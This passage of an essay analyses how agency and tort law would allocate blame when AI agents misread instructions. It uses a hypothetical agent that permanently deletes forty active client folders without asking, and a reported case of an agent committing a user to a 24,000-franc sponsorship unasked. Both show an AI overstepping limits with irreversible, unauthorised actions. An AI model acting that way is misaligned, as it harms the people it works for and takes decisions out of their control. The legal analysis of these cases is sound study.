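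What an AI agent shows the user may matter as much as how often it asks. Claude Code users reject 3 per cent of individual permission prompts but 39 per cent of the plans that the AI agent proposes before it starts. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with. Either way, a plan that states the AI agent's interpretation can work like a good read-back. When a prompt shows only a command and a folder path, the user has to work out that interpretation herself.

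The wording of an AI agent's question also affects whether it acts on an approval. Pochampally answered the agents' questions with a fixed "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agents carried out the action 97.5 per cent of the time when they had only asked for permission, but 65 per cent of the time when they had offered an alternative. The lower rate is understandable, since "yes" does not answer a question such as "old folders or former clients?"

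Anthropic's solution takes most of these decisions away from the user. In auto mode, a separate automated check reviews each command and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's systems. Claude then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. The check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the experiment with testers. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode and 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This second result is weaker evidence than the first because people may choose auto mode for different kinds of work. Anthropic also sells the product and ran much of the research. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

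An automated check can detect that a command will permanently delete forty folders, but it can't determine from the command which clients the manager meant. If the check blocks the command and the AI agent asks her, she at least gets a question about something important, rather than another routine prompt after fifty that day.

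## Which doctrines carry over to AI agents

There seems to be no reported judgment yet on an AI agent that followed a sensible but unintended reading of its user's instructions, so whether the older rules cover such a case is mostly a matter of argument. One approach is to check whether the reason for each rule between people still holds when software does the work.

### Protection for a reasonable misreading

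Agency law protects an agent who reasonably misreads an instruction, partly because agents who had to pay for such mistakes would refuse to work without detailed instructions. An AI agent doesn't pay for its mistakes, so the rule can only divide the loss between the user and the companies that supplied the product.

This weakens the case for the rule but doesn't destroy it. A supplier that had to pay for every reasonable misreading would raise its prices or make the AI agent ask about everything. The agents in *Ireland v Livingston* were also a firm of merchants working for commission, so the rule has never protected only employees. But unlike those merchants in Mauritius, a software supplier can spread a loss over thousands of customers and change the product for all of them after one bad deletion.

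The best solution is probably to keep the protection but accept fewer readings as reasonable. The test has always depended on what the agent knew or had reason to know. The assistant might need an afternoon to look through several hundred folders, which could excuse him for not checking. An AI agent with access to the server can find the newest file in every folder within seconds, so if forty folders contain files from this month, the supplier can hardly say that its software had no reason to know about them.

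Missing background is a reason for an AI agent to check more, and it should not excuse a supplier that sold the software as able to do the job. The assistant has worked with the manager for years and heard her complain about departed clients, while the AI agent may have only her message and the files. Some would object that the whole test depends on such background, but a temporary worker on his first morning lacks it too. If he is sensible, he knows that he is new and does not destroy records on a guess.

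### The duty to ask

The duty to ask makes sense when asking takes little effort and the agent can tell that an instruction is unclear. An AI agent can send a question easily, but the user's attention is limited, and people who see many approval prompts stop reading them. Models also miss ambiguities that a careful person would notice.

The duty would work better if developers decided in advance when the AI agent must stop and ask. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard of care along these lines. Before an action that is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences, the agent would have to describe its plan and get the user's confirmation. Because the kind of action triggers this check, the agent would ask before permanently deleting the folders even if it never noticed that "old" had two meanings.

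Yao applies the standard to an incident that the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and accepted a corporate sponsorship that would cost 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. His request was broad, but a sensible human assistant would have checked with him before committing him to pay $31,000.

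The related rule that serious acts need clear words carries over unchanged. It rests on the idea that people seldom mean to authorise something drastic when they give instructions in general terms. This is about the person giving the instruction, who is still human when the agent is an AI.

### Unclear words with several authors

Reading unclear words against the drafter assumes that one side chose them. But the user of an AI agent writes only the request. The deployer usually adds standing instructions that the user can't see, and the developer has trained the model to interpret both. *AI Agents are not ready* contrasts agency law, which treats each link in a chain of people as one principal and one agent, with AI models, whose behavior is shaped by trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users.

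Suppose the bookkeeping-software company has told its AI agent to "keep storage costs low". The manager's message alone might have led the agent to the departed clients' folders, but it sorts by date instead because that frees more space. It would be unfair to hold the ambiguity against the manager when the agent resolved it using an instruction she never saw.

A workable version of the rule would hold each text against its writer, and never against someone who could not read it. To find out which text led to the mistake, an expert could run the task on copies of the folders, with and without the sentence about storage. If the AI agent chose the right folders in nearly every run without that sentence, the company should be held responsible for the mistake.

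The reasons for the rule also fit standing instructions much better than they fit a user's request. A deployer writes its instructions once, can test them, and uses them for every customer, much as an insurer does with a standard policy. A manager who types a quick one-line request has none of those advantages.

### Discipline and clear orders

Discipline is meant for someone who knows the rule, wants to avoid the penalty and can behave differently next time. Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on AI agents, which make decisions people cannot interpret and operate at great speed and scale. Gabison and Xian add that to change an AI agent's incentives, people would have to understand what "motivates" it, or assume that it responds to rewards as people do. A reprimand might affect the rest of a conversation, but it does not normally change the model.

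Discipline therefore doesn't work on the software, but it still works on the people who work with it. If an employee connected the AI agent to the server against the firm's rules, the firm can investigate and discipline that employee as it would for any other violation.

The test for insubordination is still useful for sorting evidence. An investigator can check the log to see whether a clear order was in the text the model was working from, which replaces the question of whether an employee understood the order. If the AI agent broke a clear order that was in that text, better wording would probably not have helped, and the user should bear little or none of the blame. If the software had dropped the order, the fault is in how it manages long conversations. The parties need to argue about ambiguity only if there was no clear order.

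### What to compare an AI agent with

The substitution test compares what someone did with what a comparable, competent person would have done. For an AI agent, the comparison could be with a human, another model, or the same model given differently worded instructions.

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, argues that a human standard is too low for tasks that AI can do better, but that there are often too few comparable systems to set a standard from AI alone. Diamantis would therefore consider an AI system negligent if it caused injury more often than all the people and AI systems doing the same activity, taken together.

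Suppose people clear out folders 10,000 times and make 100 harmful deletions, a rate of 1 per cent, while AI agents do the job 30,000 times and make 180, a rate of 0.6 per cent. The combined rate, which sets the standard, is 280 in 40,000, or 0.7 per cent. A model with a rate of 0.8 per cent would count as negligent even though it does better than people. The standard rises as AI agents improve and do more of the work.

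But nobody has such figures for deletions, and a rate is little help in judging a single case. A model with an excellent record might still wipe a whole drive when asked to clear a cache. A court that looked only at the record would find no negligence, even though any competent person would have avoided the deletion.

Comparing the AI agent with other models can show that a safer product was possible, but the models may share flaws. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of business deployments. If the models from all three tended to sort by date, the comparison would make doing so look blameless, just as comparing an employee with coworkers makes deleting a folder unopened look blameless in an office where everyone does it.

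Rewording the request tests whether the AI agent interprets it consistently. Suppose the AI agent deletes the active clients' folders when the manager writes "clear out the old client folders", but not when she writes "remove the old client folders". Both messages are ambiguous in the same way, so the difference suggests that the AI agent had no stable interpretation. The supplier would then have trouble arguing that the AI agent had adopted a reasonable one.

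An investigator would do well to use all of these comparisons. Checking how competent people read the instruction can show whether the AI agent's reading was reasonable. Rewording the instruction can show whether the agent consistently followed that reading, and testing other models can show whether the supplier could have done better.

### How much care each side owes

Comparative fault carries over easily, because users and suppliers can both take precautions. But a court cannot divide the blame without deciding how much care each owed. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that the United States has no single federal standard of care for AI, so courts will probably put one together from various sources.

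Yao wants suppliers to build AI agents that ask for confirmation before risky acts, show how uncertain their advice is, and check from time to time that they are still pursuing the user's goal. The company that controls the records should keep them in a form nobody can secretly alter, and a court could draw conclusions against it if they are missing. A judge can examine these features more easily than the inside of a model, but they don't prove much if users have stopped reading the agent's prompts.

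Yao compares a user who sets a goal and leaves the method to the AI agent to a customer who hires an independent contractor. Such a customer is usually not responsible for how the contractor works. The user's share of the blame would rise if they knowingly switched on an autonomous mode or granted blanket authority. The comparison works fairly well when a company runs the AI agent as a service, because that company can take the contractor's place in court. It works less well when users download the software, choose the model and write the standing instructions themselves.

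In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, published one on harm caused by AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a court could reduce a user's damages if the user was careless. The Taskforce's example is a driver who follows a route planned by AI despite knowing that it is dangerous and that a safer one exists. Pinsent Masons quotes two more, of a user who ignores the system's warnings and one who does not step in when errors first appear. The Taskforce thinks this defence applies particularly well to people who use AI commercially, and stresses that it can reduce a supplier's liability but never remove it.

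In all these examples, the user could see the problem. This matters because users can't judge how a model tends to behave, especially if the developer has updated it since they last used it. Gabison and Xian also point out that it is impractical to write instructions for every situation. A fair standard can therefore require the manager to know what access the firm has granted, keep copies of important files and read a plain warning, but it should not require her to predict what the model will do or write a perfect message.

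Employer liability carries over less well. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort. A firm can still be liable for an employee who carelessly misuses AI. It can also be liable without carelessness if it owes a duty it cannot delegate, such as an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work.

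The client who paid a $4,000 tax penalty may therefore be worse off with an AI agent than with a human assistant. If the assistant carelessly deleted her records, the firm would have to pay even if it had chosen and supervised him well. If an AI agent deletes them, she has to show that a person or company was careless, or rely on her contract. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the cause of harm in most real examples is someone's use of AI, or decision not to use it. If he is right, there will usually be somebody to sue, but that person may not have been careless. If firms should pay for foreseeable harm caused by the employees they profit from, it is hard to see why they shouldn't also pay for harm caused by their software. A legislature could extend their liability to cover AI agents.

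### The verdicts

The table gives a verdict on each doctrine. "Argument" means that no court seems to have decided the point for AI agents.

| Doctrine | Premise between people | Verdict for AI agents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for a reasonable misreading | The agent would otherwise pay | Changed: protects suppliers, but fewer readings count as reasonable | Argument |
| Duty to ask | Asking is cheap and the agent can notice doubt | Changed: confirmation before irreversible acts | Argument |
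| Clear words for serious acts | People seldom authorise drastic acts in general terms | Carries over | Argument |
| Reading against the drafter | One side chose the words | Changed: each text counts against its own author | Argument |
| Discipline | Penalties deter | Fails for software | Argument |
| Clear-order test | The employee understood the order | Changed: a way to sort evidence from logs | Argument |
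| Substitution test | Comparable people exist | Changed: needs several comparisons | Argument |
| Comparative fault | Both sides can take care | Carries over | California statute; non-binding English statement |
| Employer liability for torts | The employee commits a tort | Fails, unless a legislature extends it | Non-binding English statement |
| Agent's right to indemnity | The agent has paid for a loss | Fails for software, which never pays | Argument |
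| Principal bound by contracts with outsiders | The principal chose to act through someone else | Carries over | Statute in nearly every US state |

### The client folders again

Suppose an employee of the accounting firm gives the AI agent full access to the server, which has no backups. The manager asks the agent to clear out the old client folders, and it permanently deletes those of the forty active clients without asking anyone. The firm loses $50,000.

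The bookkeeping-software company would say that the firm wrote an ambiguous message, granted more access than the job required, and could have bought recoverable storage for $120 a year. The firm would answer that managers write such messages every day, that the AI agent could see this month's files in the folders, and that the company did not need to let its product delete anything permanently.

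JOLT Digest analyses human oversight of AI using the American judge Learned Hand's formula, under which failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. Suppose the firm has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing $50,000 this way, an expected loss of $500. Its precaution would have cost $120, so it was negligent. If the company could have delayed permanent deletion by thirty days for $5 per customer, it was negligent too, and it failed to take a much cheaper precaution. The company was also better placed to know how often its product made such mistakes.

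On these facts, the company might reasonably bear 60 per cent of the loss and the firm 40 per cent, so the firm would recover $30,000. A court that counted only carelessness affecting how the instruction was read would ignore the missing backups and give the firm a smaller share of the loss. But if the employee had switched off a confirmation step after reading a plain warning about permanent deletion, the firm's share might rise to 60 per cent. It would then recover $20,000 in England or California, and nothing in a state that bars recovery at 50 or 51 per cent fault. If the contract limited the company's liability to $1,200, the firm could be held to that amount however the court divided the fault.

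How the company and the developer split the suppliers' share would depend on the tests described above. If the model made the same choice whatever the company's standing instructions were, more of that share should fall on the developer. If it made that choice only when told to save storage, the company should bear nearly all of the share.

Suppose a mother pays $20 a month for a consumer AI agent on her home computer. She writes, "Clear out the old school folders," meaning the ones from her son's former school. The AI agent permanently deletes every school folder created before 2020, including her daughter's, which are still in use. Recovering them costs $800. The mother had accepted the default settings, which gave the AI agent access to all her files, and she had no backup.

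The supplier should bear all or nearly all of this loss. It chose the default settings, and it must know that many people don't back up their files at home. The mother's message was no more careless than most. If the AI agent had first told her that it would permanently delete thirty folders changed that month, and she had clicked "yes" without reading, her share of the loss might be 30 per cent and she would recover $560.

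In both versions, the outcome depends mostly on the lack of a confirmation step. If the AI agent's reading was reasonable and it had no duty to ask, the old agency rule would leave the whole loss with the user. Suppliers will therefore argue that asking for confirmation would only have annoyed people, and they will sometimes be right. That argument is weak for a rare, permanent deletion of files still in use.

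### Whether protected users become careless

If suppliers pay for most mistakes, users have less reason to word their requests clearly or keep backups. One answer is to make each side's share of the loss depend on how careful it was. Rasmusen, drawing on work by the economist Bengt Holmström, describes another, which is to punish both sides.

Dividing the loss according to how careful each party was is more practical than punishing both, even though courts will sometimes get the shares wrong. If both were punished, the mother would receive nothing and the supplier would pay an $800 fine. Each would then face the full loss and have a strong reason to prevent it. But the mother would gain nothing by reporting the deletion, so the supplier might never have to pay.

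Users also suffer losses that money does not repair. The mother may never recover some of the photographs, and she will spend days trying. Most of the accounting firm's loss is financial, so it has less reason of this kind to be careful, which is another argument for expecting more care from firms than from consumers.

### What insurers pay for

A firm that recovers only $1,200 from its supplier may turn to its own insurer. Most cyber policies cover losses from a security event, such as an attack on a server. But an AI agent can cause a loss without one, by using access that the company gave it, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) calls this "the PocketOS problem", because the PocketOS deletion involved no attacker and the AI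 agent's token was valid. The accounting firm would have the same difficulty.

Other policies may exclude AI altogether. General liability insurance pays for certain claims that outsiders bring against a business, but Jones Day (2026) reports that insurers can now add a standard exclusion for losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence". If the firm's AI agent wiped a client's hard disk, the firm might have to pay the client's claim itself because of the exclusion. Trout and colleagues criticise the standard definition for treating systems that only write text like systems that take actions, although their risks are very different.

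Many insurance policies don't mention AI, which insurers call silent cover. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) reports an estimate that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent cover. The omission can help the policyholder, because many courts read an unclear policy against the insurer.

Observers disagree about whether insurers are withdrawing cover for AI. In August 2026 Claims Journal found that insurers were mostly clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally said in November that insurers were removing AI from policies faster than they were adding it. Kenneally's company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risks, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. Both accounts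 may be right, but about different policies. According to Infosecurity Magazine, leading cyber insurers are adding cover for AI while liability insurers are excluding it.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had taken a visible position on 461 of the possible combinations. They offered cover in 52.7 per cent of these, excluded it in 19.7 per cent and left it unclear in the rest. These figures reflect what insurers say publicly, and their contracts may well cover less.

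Specialist AI policies offer up to $50 million of cover, but cyber policies often have a much lower limit for AI losses than for others. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays at most $500,000 on an AI claim. Even $500,000 would be more than enough for the accounting firm, if its policy covered accidental deletion by the firm's own software.

Some insurers may also refuse to cover failures of the underlying model, because one defect could affect thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues recommend this exclusion for now, but admit that without proper logs it is often impossible to tell a model's error from a customer's faulty settings. The firm could then have to argue with its insurer, as with its supplier, about whether the model or the firm's own settings caused the failure.

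Insurers may nevertheless establish a standard of care for users before the courts do. Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters ask how much human oversight an AI agent has, what it can access, and whether the business can reverse its changes. A firm that gave an AI agent full access and kept no backups might have to pay more for cover or go without it. Something similar happened with electricity after American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with its hazards. The law never made the organization's standards compulsory as such, but building codes and court decisions eventually relied on them.
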